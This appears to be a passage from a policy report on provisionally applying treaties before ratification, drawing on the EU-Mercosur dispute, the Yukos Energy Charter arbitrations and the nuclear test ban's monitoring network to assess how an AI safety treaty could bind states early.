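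The interim agreement has applied since 1 May 2026. On 10 May, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The court's vice-president refused the suspension on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, and the possibility that the decision was unlawful was not enough to show this, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Poland's main case is still pending, and the opinion the Parliament requested could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). By then, the agreement may have applied for more than a year and a half without the Parliament's consent.

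An AI company that challenged an early obligation in the EU's courts would have to meet the same test to get it suspended. Lost revenue normally does not count as irreparable harm, so the obligation would probably stay in place until the final judgment.

The Commission's defenders have good arguments. Kübek considers the split lawful and points out that it gave the European Parliament more formal power, because the Parliament must consent to a stand-alone trade agreement. If the Council had provisionally applied the trade part of the larger agreement instead, the Parliament would have had no formal say over that step. A definite rejection by the Parliament would also end provisional application. Schramm adds that the EU needed to show its partners that it keeps its commitments. The public had also had enough time for debate, after 25 years of negotiations and repeated protests by farmers.

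Those arguments work better against the complaints about debate and reversal than against the one about consent. MercoPress reports that on the South American side, the agreement applies to the countries that have completed ratification. So their legislatures approved the text before it bound those countries, while the directly elected European Parliament has not voted on it.

### Whether early application can respect parliaments

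Supporters of an early start have proposed or used several safeguards, the most complete of which is for parliament to approve provisional application beforehand. Finland requires this for any provision that would need parliamentary approval anyway. Austria told the UN in 2012 that it does the same "in order to respect democratic legitimacy".

Provisional application can be useful even when a parliament is ready to approve the treaty itself. A treaty that needs forty ratifications has to wait for the slowest of the forty, and provisional application lets the countries that have already voted begin without the rest. Most of the states that provisionally applied the CFE Treaty in July 1992 had already voted and were waiting for others. A parliament could also vote first on a few urgent articles and take longer over the rest of the treaty.

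Legislatures can do part of the work before negotiators finish. Under the trade promotion laws that the United States used, with interruptions, from 1974 to 2021, Congress set negotiating objectives in advance and promised to vote on the resulting agreement by a fixed deadline, without amendments. A similar law for AI would give Congress an early say and give the other side some confidence that a vote would follow. But Congress would have to pass that law first, and it could still reject the final agreement. Requiring approval before the obligations take effect removes the complaint about consent entirely, but it makes the start date depend on how fast the legislature moves.

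An expiry date is a weaker safeguard because it does not require parliament's consent at the start, but the executive must win a vote to keep the obligation in force. The Swiss deadline can be met by sending parliament a document. A deadline that ended the obligation unless parliament approved it would be much stricter.

Executives also find ways around deadlines. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end military operations after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the deadline by arguing that the operations did not amount to "hostilities". Developers could also postpone large training runs until a compute threshold expired. Governments might then face most of the political opposition to a limit and gain only a short delay.

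Governments can also limit early obligations to those they can carry out under powers they already hold. Germany and Canada broadly follow this rule, and the American statement to the UN points the same way. This takes nothing from parliament, which has already passed the laws the government uses. In many countries, an early duty to warn other governments about AI incidents could meet this standard, at least for incidents officials already know about, but a cap on private training runs mostly could not.

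The weakness of this safeguard is that an official can stretch an old law to fit a new purpose. Parliament may have granted a power over industrial supplies in wartime without imagining that a minister would use it to restrict AI research under a treaty. The safeguard works best where courts can quickly review the government's reading of the law, but the Mercosur litigation suggests that this review may be slow.

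### Risks that nobody voted for

The remaining reply is that waiting can also harm people who never consented to the risk, because a company could train a dangerous system while a parliament is still considering the treaty. Many of those people may live in countries whose parliaments have no authority over the company. Kenyans and Peruvians, for example, do not elect US senators, but a catastrophe caused by an American system could harm them.

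This reply shows that doing nothing is not neutral, but it does less to justify acting without parliament. A president is no more accountable to voters in Kenya than the Senate is, so the interests of foreigners are a reason for early protection but not for having the executive provide it. The reply also assumes that the early obligation would reduce the danger, which is doubtful for a compute threshold that nobody can check.

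The same reasoning could excuse almost any emergency decree. A government relying on it should have to show that the danger may well arrive before parliament could vote. That is often hard to show, because parliaments can act very quickly. The British government introduced its main coronavirus law on 19 March 2020, and it took effect on 25 March. When treaties wait for years, the reason is usually that they have low priority or other countries are slow, and seldom that a parliament needs that long to decide.

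A government that thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify binding its country at once should normally ask parliament for an urgent vote. If parliament considers the evidence and refuses, the executive can no longer say that nobody has voted on the risk. The case for acting before a vote is strongest in an emergency that leaves no time to assemble the legislature, but even then an obligation lasting a few weeks would be long enough for members to return and vote.

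## What the Energy Charter cases show about being bound early

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaking the treaty, and in October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the awards. The case is the best evidence that provisional application creates real legal obligations. It is also the most expensive example of the problem behind the democratic objection, because Russia was held to a treaty that its parliament had never approved.

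The Energy Charter Treaty promotes investment and trade in energy. It needed thirty ratifications to enter into force, which it did in April 1998. Governments that join promise, among other things, not to expropriate foreign investors without compensation. Under Article 26, an investor who thinks a government has broken such a promise can take that government to international arbitration, where a panel of independent arbitrators, rather than a national court, decides the dispute.

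### How Article 45 works

Under Article 45 of the *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994), every signatory automatically agrees to apply the treaty provisionally until it enters into force for that state. Russia therefore kept applying the treaty provisionally after it entered into force in 1998 for the states that had ratified it.

The first paragraph also contains a limitation clause. A signatory must apply the treaty "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with its own "constitution, laws or regulations". Most of the later litigation was about these words.

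The second paragraph, which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) reproduces in its Yukos judgment, lets a government opt out by declaring when it signs that it cannot accept provisional application. Neither that government nor its investors can then demand provisional application from others. The government must still apply the part of the treaty on institutions, as far as its laws allow. Russia made no such declaration.

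Under the third paragraph, a signatory can end provisional application by giving written notice that it does not intend to become a party, and the notice takes effect after 60 days. A state that has ratified can give notice only after five years, and it remains bound for another year after that. In both cases, investments that foreigners made before the state left stay protected for a further 20 years.

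Ending provisional application normally preserves only rights that have already arisen, but this tail also covers what a government does to those investments after it leaves. Russia gave notice in August 2009, so if a foreign company built a pipeline there in 2005, the treaty protects that pipeline until October 2029. An annex lists the few signatories that refused the tail.

### From Georgia to Yukos

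*Kardassopoulos v. Georgia* was the first case in which arbitrators had to decide whether the treaty bound a state before it entered into force. Ioannis Kardassopoulos, a Greek businessman, had invested in an oil pipeline in Georgia, and the Georgian government cancelled the venture's rights in the mid-1990s. Greece and Georgia had both signed the treaty by then, but it was not yet in force. On 6 July 2007 the tribunal held that Georgia had to act as if the treaty were already in force. The limitation clause did not help Georgia because, as Bitter's *The Arbitration Option in Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty* notes, the tribunal asked only whether national law accepted provisional application in principle. In 2010 the tribunal ordered Georgia to pay Kardassopoulos about $15 million plus interest.

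The Yukos claims were more than three thousand times larger. Yukos was one of Russia's biggest oil companies, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had criticised President Putin. Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities imposed huge tax demands on the company and auctioned a key production business to cover them, according to *Russian Federation loses appeal concerning the Yukos arbitration* (2020), a summary by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary. Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006.

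Three shareholders had already begun proceedings against Russia in 2004. They were Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum, both registered in Cyprus, and Yukos Universal, registered in the Isle of Man. The arbitration took place in The Hague, so Russia could ask Dutch courts to set aside the result.

On 30 November 2009 the tribunal ruled in three interim awards that it could hear the claims. *Provisional Application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (Bench Nieuwveld, 2010) attributes the label "Limitation Clause" to those awards. In its final awards of 18 July 2014, the tribunal found that Russia had aimed the tax measures at bankrupting Yukos, to remove Khodorkovsky as a potential opponent of Putin and to acquire the company's assets. It awarded Hulley almost $40 billion, Veteran Petroleum $8.2 billion and Yukos Universal $1.8 billion.

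On 20 April 2016 The Hague District Court (2016) ruled for Russia and set aside all the awards because it thought the arbitrators had lacked jurisdiction. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that judgment on 18 February 2020 and reinstated the awards.

In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands made the appeal court's ruling on jurisdiction final (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, 2021). But it found that the appeal court should have considered Russia's allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. It sent that question to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rejected the allegation in February 2024.

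The Dutch litigation ended on 17 October 2025, when the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's remaining complaints. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) reports that the court rejected Russia's fraud argument because Russia had raised it too late. The court also refused to suspend the case over two shareholders' move from Cyprus to the Isle of Man in 2023. By then interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion, The Jerusalem Post reported.

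The arbitrators and judges disagreed about much else, but none of them treated provisional application as only a political promise. Even the District Court, which sided with Russia, held only that the arbitration article fell outside what Russia had agreed to apply early.

### Three readings of the limitation clause

The limitation clause is sixteen words long, and the tribunal and the Dutch courts read it in three ways.

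The Yukos tribunal adopted a whole-treaty reading of the clause, which it called "all or nothing". On this reading, a country must apply the entire treaty as long as its law allows it to apply treaties provisionally. The tribunal noted that Article 45 begins with a promise to apply "this Treaty", and reasoned that "such provisional application" must therefore refer to the treaty as a whole. It also thought it odd for a state's own law to decide which of its international duties counted, and said drafters who wanted that result would have had to write it clearly.

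Russia argued for an article-by-article reading, and the District Court agreed. Under this reading, a state would compare each article with its own law and apply only those that don't conflict with it. As Bitter explains, the court relied on the words "to the extent", which suggest that a treaty can apply in part. It added that a regulation is unlikely to forbid provisional application in general, so the mention of "regulations" makes more sense if the comparison is with single articles. Similar words appear in the rule on signatories that opt out, where they can only refer to conflicts with particular provisions on the treaty's institutions.

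On appeal, the shareholders proposed a category reading, which the Court of Appeal accepted. Under this reading, a state must apply the whole treaty except for any kinds of provision that its law excludes from provisional application. A country whose constitution barred the early application of tax clauses, for instance, would be exempt from those clauses, but no country could escape an article merely because it conflicted with a national statute. The court thought that this reading gave a meaning to both "such" and "to the extent". It also thought that an article-by-article test would leave investors too uncertain about their protection under a treaty that was supposed to offer them stable conditions.

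The Supreme Court leaned towards the category reading in 2021 but did not settle the matter, so the meaning of the clause is still partly open after seventeen years of proceedings involving $50 billion. The court thought the point uncertain enough that it might have had to consult the EU's Court of Justice, but found this unnecessary because the Court of Appeal had ruled against Russia even on Russia's own reading.

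### Why the courts disagreed about arbitration

The judgments of 2016 and 2020 differed less over how to divide up the treaty than over the word "inconsistent".

The Hague District Court gave the word a wide meaning. An article could conflict with Russian law if the law prohibited it, if the law contained no basis for it, or if it did not fit the principles of the legal system. The Yukos dispute concerned taxation, which is an exercise of public power, and the court found that only a legal provision approved by the Russian parliament could subject the state to arbitration over such acts. None existed, and parliament had not ratified the treaty, which would have supplied one. The court therefore concluded that Article 26 did not apply before ratification and that the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction.

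The Court of Appeal held that two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. A state can offer investors arbitration under a treaty while its national law sends similar disputes to the courts. The court reasoned that provisional application would have little practical effect if an article could apply early only where national law already provided for the same thing. The Supreme Court confirmed this part of the judgment. Under the treaty's wording, national law must not conflict with an article applied early, but it need not contain a matching rule.

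The Court of Appeal then examined Russian law and ruled against Russia on that too. Russia's foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly mentioned international dispute settlement. Its law on treaties let the government apply provisions early even if they departed from federal statutes, and its Constitutional Court had accepted this. When the government sent the Energy Charter Treaty to parliament in August 1996, it identified no problem in its explanatory note with arbitration or with applying the arbitration article provisionally.

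Russian law also gave the government six months to submit a provisionally applied treaty to parliament. The government took far longer, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not limit provisional application. A deadline like Switzerland's might therefore work well in domestic politics without releasing the country from its obligations to other states.

The Court of Appeal had the better argument about the text, since "not inconsistent with" naturally describes an absence of conflict. Russia could also have avoided the problem by making a declaration when it signed. But the District Court had a legitimate concern. Bitter describes its judgment as emphasising a state's right to protect its constitutional separation of powers, while the tribunal gave priority to international law. He points out that the Vienna Convention does not rank the considerations that led the judges to different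 conclusions.

### What the same clause would do in an AI treaty

If drafters copied the limitation clause into an AI treaty with a training compute threshold, whether the threshold applied before ratification would depend on both the country's law and which reading of the clause a court adopted.

| The country's law | Whole-treaty reading | Category reading | Article-by-article reading, with the 2016 test |
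|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids all provisional application | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Forbids it for clauses that restrict private companies | Probably applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Allows it, but guarantees companies the right to train models of any size | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Allows it, and has no law on training runs | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |

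The last row matters most, because few countries have a law that limits training runs. If a court followed the 2016 judgment, the threshold would bind almost no governments before ratification, so the early start would achieve very little. If it followed the 2020 judgment, the threshold would bind governments that had no legal power to enforce it against a company.

Drafters who want the threshold to apply early would do better to require each government to pass the necessary law before its early obligations begin. A general reference to national law leaves a court to decide whether the threshold applies early, and the court may not rule for a decade.

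### Better limitation clauses

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Guideline 12, a limit on provisional application "needs only to be sufficiently clear" in the treaty or in a separate agreement. The Commission gives Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty as an example. But two Dutch courts had already disagreed about what Article 45 meant by the time the Commission finished its work in 2021, so drafters should probably aim for more clarity than the guideline requires.

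One remedy is to list by number the articles that apply early, as the CFE protocol and New START did. An AI treaty might list the articles on incident reporting and the exchange of technical contacts, and state that all others apply only from entry into force. A court could then see what a state had agreed to without studying that state's constitution. The treaty should also state whether the article on disputes applies early, because the Yukos jurisdiction fight was about whether that article applied.

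An AI safety treaty could also require governments to declare, when they sign, which of their laws conflict with it. The Energy Charter Treaty let a government opt out of provisional application completely, but never required it to say which of its laws conflicted with which articles. Gazzini (2010), in *Provisional Application of the Energy Charter Treaty*, argues that the limitation clause is independent of the opt-out, so Russia could rely on the clause without making a declaration. The Yukos tribunal took the same view. This was fair to Russia, but other signatories could not know what Russia had accepted until a dispute arose.

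An AI treaty could require each signatory to identify the articles it cannot apply before ratification and the law that prevents it. A government could not later rely on an obstacle it had failed to declare. Two rivals could then compare their exemptions before the limits took effect, and either could refuse to go ahead if the other had exempted too much. However, cautious legal advisers would declare every possible conflict, and the early obligations might shrink to almost nothing, though this would at least be visible on the day of signature.

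Gazzini also argues that a state can rely only on laws that existed when it signed. Drafters should write this limit into the clause. Otherwise a government that regretted a compute threshold could ask its legislature to pass a conflicting law and then claim the threshold no longer applied.

Trade agreements contain a simpler model. The free trade agreement between the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and the Southern African Customs Union lets any member apply the agreement provisionally if that member's "constitutional requirements permit". The government checks its own law first and must then notify the depositary, so everyone knows who has agreed and from what date. This is slower than an automatic clause, but it leaves much less for a court to decide.

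### Who could sue

The size of the Yukos awards depended as much on Article 26 as on Article 45. Under Article 26, each government gives its "unconditional consent" to arbitration with foreign investors. The treaty also defines investors and investments very broadly. A company qualifies as a foreign investor if it was formed under another member's law, and an investment can be almost any asset connected with energy, including shares and intellectual property.

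Russia objected that the shareholders were foreign in name only, because Russian businessmen controlled them. The Court of Appeal replied that the drafters could have required a closer connection with Cyprus or the Isle of Man but had not. Russians could therefore sue their own government through companies abroad.

An AI safety treaty need not let investors bring claims against governments, as Article 26 does. Governments would normally owe its duties to each other, so if one ignored the compute threshold during the provisional period, only other states could bring a claim. Damages would also be hard to calculate, because a government that did not receive an incident report has lost information and perhaps some safety, whereas the Yukos shareholders lost shares with a market value. Without private claims, an early AI obligation is very unlikely to produce a $50 billion award.

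Private claims might still be useful if they were limited to breaches of confidentiality. A developer that had to show inspectors its training records would want a remedy against leaks, and it might not trust its own government to press the case. The duty of confidentiality should also continue after a state stops applying the treaty, because its inspectors would remember what they had seen. There is no similar reason to keep a compute threshold in force for another 20 years.

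### Claims under existing investment treaties

Even if an AI treaty gave companies no right to bring claims, they could still use the rights they have under existing investment treaties. More than 2,000 of these treaties are in force, most of them between two countries, and many allow foreign investors to take the host government to arbitration. A foreign company that owned a data centre might bring a claim if the government enforced a compute threshold against it before the AI treaty was ratified. It could argue that the threshold had destroyed most of the investment's value, or that the government had encouraged it to build and then changed the rules.

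In such a claim, the AI company would complain that the state had complied with a treaty it was applying provisionally, whereas the investors in Yukos complained that a state had broken one.

No AI company appears to have brought an investment claim over a safety rule, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Governments have a good record of defending genuine public health measures. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over the country's cigarette packaging rules, and held that the rules were a valid use of the state's power to protect health. A government could make a similar defence of an AI safety threshold if it applied the threshold equally to domestic and foreign developers and published its reasons.

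But early application could weaken that defence. Investment treaties commonly require a government to follow due process of law when it takes property. A minister who shut down a training run under an unratified treaty, without a statute authorising the order, would be in a much weaker legal position than one who enforced an act of parliament.

Nationality rules would exclude some of the most important companies from investment treaty protection. An American developer working in the United States is not a foreign investor there, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. Companies sometimes get around this by owning a business through a subsidiary in a third country, much as the owners of Yukos's shareholders did. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company to bring a claim against Australia, but in 2015 a tribunal refused to hear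 it because the dispute was already foreseeable when Philip Morris restructured. A developer that wants this protection against an AI treaty would need to reorganise well before governments start negotiating one.

The wording of each investment treaty also matters. Other former Yukos shareholders brought a claim under the treaty between Spain and Russia. In early 2016, a Swedish appeal court ruled that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, according to Global Arbitration News (2016).

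Signatories could agree that measures taken under the AI treaty, including during provisional application, do not breach the investment treaties between them. This would not affect investors from countries that had not signed. It might also be less effective against claims over existing investments, since arbitrators could be reluctant to remove protection retroactively.

### Winning an award and collecting it

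The Yukos shareholders have a final award but have collected very little of it. In 2024 they obtained the sale of trademarks held by a Russian state enterprise for €1.6 million, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’*, an analysis by a Warsaw research centre. That is less than $1 for every $30,000 Russia owes. The seized brands included Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya vodka, according to Loyens & Loeff, a law firm that represented the shareholders. The shareholders have also had a plot of land in London seized. In 2017 a Belgian court cancelled an earlier seizure of Russian property and bank accounts.

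Enforcement abroad has been slow because Russia claims immunity as a state. The shareholders applied to the English courts in January 2015, and the case was then paused for years during the Dutch proceedings. In 2023 an English judge held that the Dutch rulings prevented Russia from arguing again that it had never agreed to arbitrate. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in February 2025, and four months later the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to its *The Russian Federation (Appellant) v Hulley Enterprises Limited*. By then the English case had taken more than ten years, mostly on the question of whether the courts could act at all.

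The frozen reserves of Russia's central bank are unlikely to be a source of payment. OSW notes that the G7 countries froze them by a political decision and that central bank property has special legal protection. It thinks the chances of recovering the full sum are slim.

The 2025 judgment confirmed that Russia owed the money, which is valuable to creditors who can wait and who know where Russian assets are. A law firm for the shareholders made the broader claim that the judgment underscored "the inviolability of international law and treaties" (Meerdink, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end*), but that is hard to accept when Russia has not paid.

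Provisional application changed Russia's conduct even less. Yukos no longer exists, its assets went to the state oil company Rosneft, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. Russia stopped applying the treaty provisionally in 2009, before the arbitrators had ruled on jurisdiction. When the Supreme Court sent the fraud question back in 2021, the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation (2021) welcomed the decision and said the awards had been restored only "for a short period of time".

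Russia is an extreme case, and a government that depended more on foreign investment might have paid or settled. The threat of an award may also have restrained other signatories without a case reaching court. But a government that believed its lead in AI was at stake could behave much as Russia did, and even if it paid, money would be a poor remedy for a dangerous training run. The awards also came eleven years after the Yukos dispute began in 2003, and a developer could train dozens more models in that time.

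Other signatories of an AI treaty would need a faster response than litigation. According to the United Nations commentary, they may suspend provisional application towards a state that commits a serious breach and resume it once that state has remedied the breach. Suspension would help enforce a compute threshold only if they discovered the offending training run while it was still under way.

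## What the nuclear test ban's monitoring network achieved without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is the best evidence that states can build monitoring before a treaty takes effect. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force, but its signatories have built a worldwide network that has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

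In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, but the network's data were too weak to show whether this was true. Inspectors might have found out more, but nobody can send them until the treaty is in force.

### Why the treaty has stalled

The treaty enters into force 180 days after the 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The CTBTO, the body in Vienna that runs the monitoring network, is formally the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, because the organisation itself will not exist until the treaty is in force.

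Britain, China and Russia, among others, did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. The treaty therefore could not take effect until every state on a list of reactor owners had ratified it, and the list included all three without singling them out. India objected to this rule and blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it over India's objection.

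By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to enter into force were still missing, according to CTBTO (2026). Of those nine states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

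Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. President Putin presented this as matching the American position. Russia is still a signatory, so it kept its seat on the commission and still hosts monitoring stations.

Signatories to the test ban are not entirely free to test before it enters into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention bars them from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and in September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear explosion would do so. Governments that signed an AI treaty could issue a similar statement about a particular kind of training run. This would remove much of the doubt about what Article 18 covers, but only for states that had signed. India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed the test ban, have carried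 out every confirmed nuclear test since it opened for signature.

### How building could begin in 1996

The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so someone other than the treaty's own organisation had to build it beforehand.

On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories met in New York and adopted a resolution that created the preparatory commission. The commission first met the next day, and its secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997. Every state that signs the treaty automatically becomes a member of the commission.

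The resolution gave the commission the standing of an international organisation and the power to make agreements with the countries that host its stations. Members pay annual dues based on the UN scale. A state that has not paid a year after receiving its bill loses its vote, unless the commission accepts that the reason was beyond the state's control.

The resolution also let the commission operate the system provisionally. Engineers must run a worldwide network to know whether it works, and running it produces data about real explosions. All signatories already receive this data, although the network's official purpose is to supply data to the treaty's parties after entry into force (CTBTO, 2025).

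Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this combination fairly easily. A clause requiring monitoring equipment to be ready when the treaty enters into force would give a preparatory commission a reason to build it as well as write manuals. But unless the commission were also allowed to operate the equipment provisionally, it might sit unused for decades.

### What the signatories built

The complete network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It uses four technologies. A station is certified once it meets the commission's technical specifications. The table shows the network's status at the end of 2025, using data mostly from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

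| Facility | What it measures | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | The same, to help locate and measure events | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
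| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Shock waves and sound can show that something exploded, but only radioactivity can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The most useful traces after an underground test are radioactive forms of xenon. As *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* explains, xenon is a noble gas, so it is more likely than particles to escape from the ground and does not react chemically in the air. The radioactive forms also decay quickly. Half of any xenon-133, one of the main forms, is gone in just over five days.

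Building the network has taken much longer than the negotiators probably expected. The first facilities received certification in 2000 and the 300th in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. The total rose by only seven in the next six years, because the remaining sites present the hardest logistical and political problems. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations.

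The CTBTO's 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, which it totals as about $139 million by counting a euro as a dollar. About 80% of the budget normally goes to verification. The secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025. Funding has become less certain, since members had paid only about 84% of their 2025 dues by the end of 2025, compared with about 95% of their 2024 dues by the end of 2024.

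An AI monitoring body would probably not need hundreds of stations on remote islands, so its costs could be very different. But the test ban shows that governments will pay for verification on this scale for decades without a treaty in force.

### How data reach member states

A station sends its measurements to Vienna almost immediately by satellite, mobile network, internet or cable. The International Data Centre there, part of the CTBTO, processes them in several steps.

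Software first searches the seismic data for sudden changes. It divides the average strength of the signal over a short period by the average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that this method is robust because it does not depend on the signal's shape. The software then looks for detections at different stations that could have come from one event, and estimates where and when it happened. Human analysts correct the results and publish them in a reviewed bulletin.

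Governments receive both the raw data and the analysis. After North Korea's test of 3 September 2017, they received raw data at once and the first automatic analysis about an hour later, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*. More refined automatic results followed after four and six hours, and the analysts' bulletin came out on 5 September.

The treaty leaves it to member states, not the CTBTO, to decide whether an explosion was nuclear, and they can study the data at their own national centres. This suits a body whose treaty is not in force, because its staff can describe a signal without accusing anyone. Governments can also check the CTBTO's analysis against the raw data instead of having to trust it. Many smaller countries lack the specialists to do this, and the CTBTO has helped 17 of them set up or revive a national centre since 2022.

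### The North Korean tests

The network had its first serious trial on 9 October 2006, when North Korea conducted its first nuclear test. The network was only about 60% complete and running in test mode. It still delivered its analysis within the treaty's time limits, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*.

The table shows four of the six tests. The station counts and magnitudes come from the CTBTO and the Arms Control Association. The yields are estimates from Yao and colleagues (2018), which core-man reproduces in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

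| Date | Seismic stations that detected it | Magnitude | Estimated yield | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 4.1 | About 0.5 kilotons | Found after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 4.5 | About 8 kilotons | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 94 | 4.9 | About 14 kilotons | Found after about 55 days |
| 3 September 2017 | 131 | 6.1 | About 109 kilotons | None found |

The network also detected both 2016 tests, which Yao and colleagues estimated at about 11 and 18 kilotons. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* mentions xenon only for the 2006 and 2013 tests.

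Detection improved partly because the network grew and partly because the explosions were larger. Analysts could locate a test to within 880 square kilometres in 2006 and to within 109 in 2017. This matters for any future inspection because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres.

Finding radioactivity was much harder. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133. In 2013 stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon about eight weeks after the explosion, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 could have remained. No station found any after the 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea had contained over 99.9% of the radioactive material, and notes that the event might have been a large conventional explosion meant to look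 nuclear. Few experts believed that, but the network's data could not rule it out.

Estimates of size were also uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, sets out a common formula in NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*:

magnitude = 0.75 × log(yield in kilotons) + k

The constant k depends on the geology of the test site, and nobody outside North Korea knew its value there. NORSAR used a value of 4.3 from a Russian site, which gives a yield of 250 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.1. If k were 4.5, the same magnitude would mean about 136 kilotons. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* reports another team's estimate of 148 to 328 kilotons and an American intelligence estimate of 140.

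These tests are good evidence that the network works, but they don't show how well it would detect a country trying to hide a test. North Korea announced all six, and most had yields well above the network's detection threshold. Several governments would also have detected the explosions with their own instruments. The network added evidence that every signatory could examine, including those with no seismologists of their own and those unwilling to rely on American intelligence.

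The network's data could also support action outside the treaty. Five days after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions under its own powers. An AI monitoring body could supply evidence in the same way before its treaty was in force, although the Council would be unlikely to act against one of its permanent members.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. President Trump had announced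 in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, answered the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on that date. Eleven days later, after American officials had given more details, he confirmed in a second statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the officials named (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were "far below that level", so the data alone could not show what caused them.

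JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) presents the two statements together. They are compatible, but the first was more reassuring than the data justified, because the network cannot rule out an explosion too small for it to identify.

The American case relies on a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, which recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. NORSAR found that the pattern of waves could fit an explosion, but said that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive as well.

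With the constant that NORSAR used for North Korea, the signal's magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 9 tonnes of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a nuclear test of about 170 to 340 tonnes in such a cavity, an ordinary explosion of 9 tonnes or a small earthquake. The formula for converting magnitude to yield is not calibrated for Lop Nur or for such weak events, so these figures are very rough.

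Better analysis could detect more events in the same recordings. Kitov searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals that resembled known earlier events in the region. The search found 30 events, whereas the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 occurred at times of day that suggest mining or other industry. The search was automatic, and analysts would still have to review the results. It shows that the network records many small events that are missing from its routine bulletin, but it does not show that China tested a weapon.

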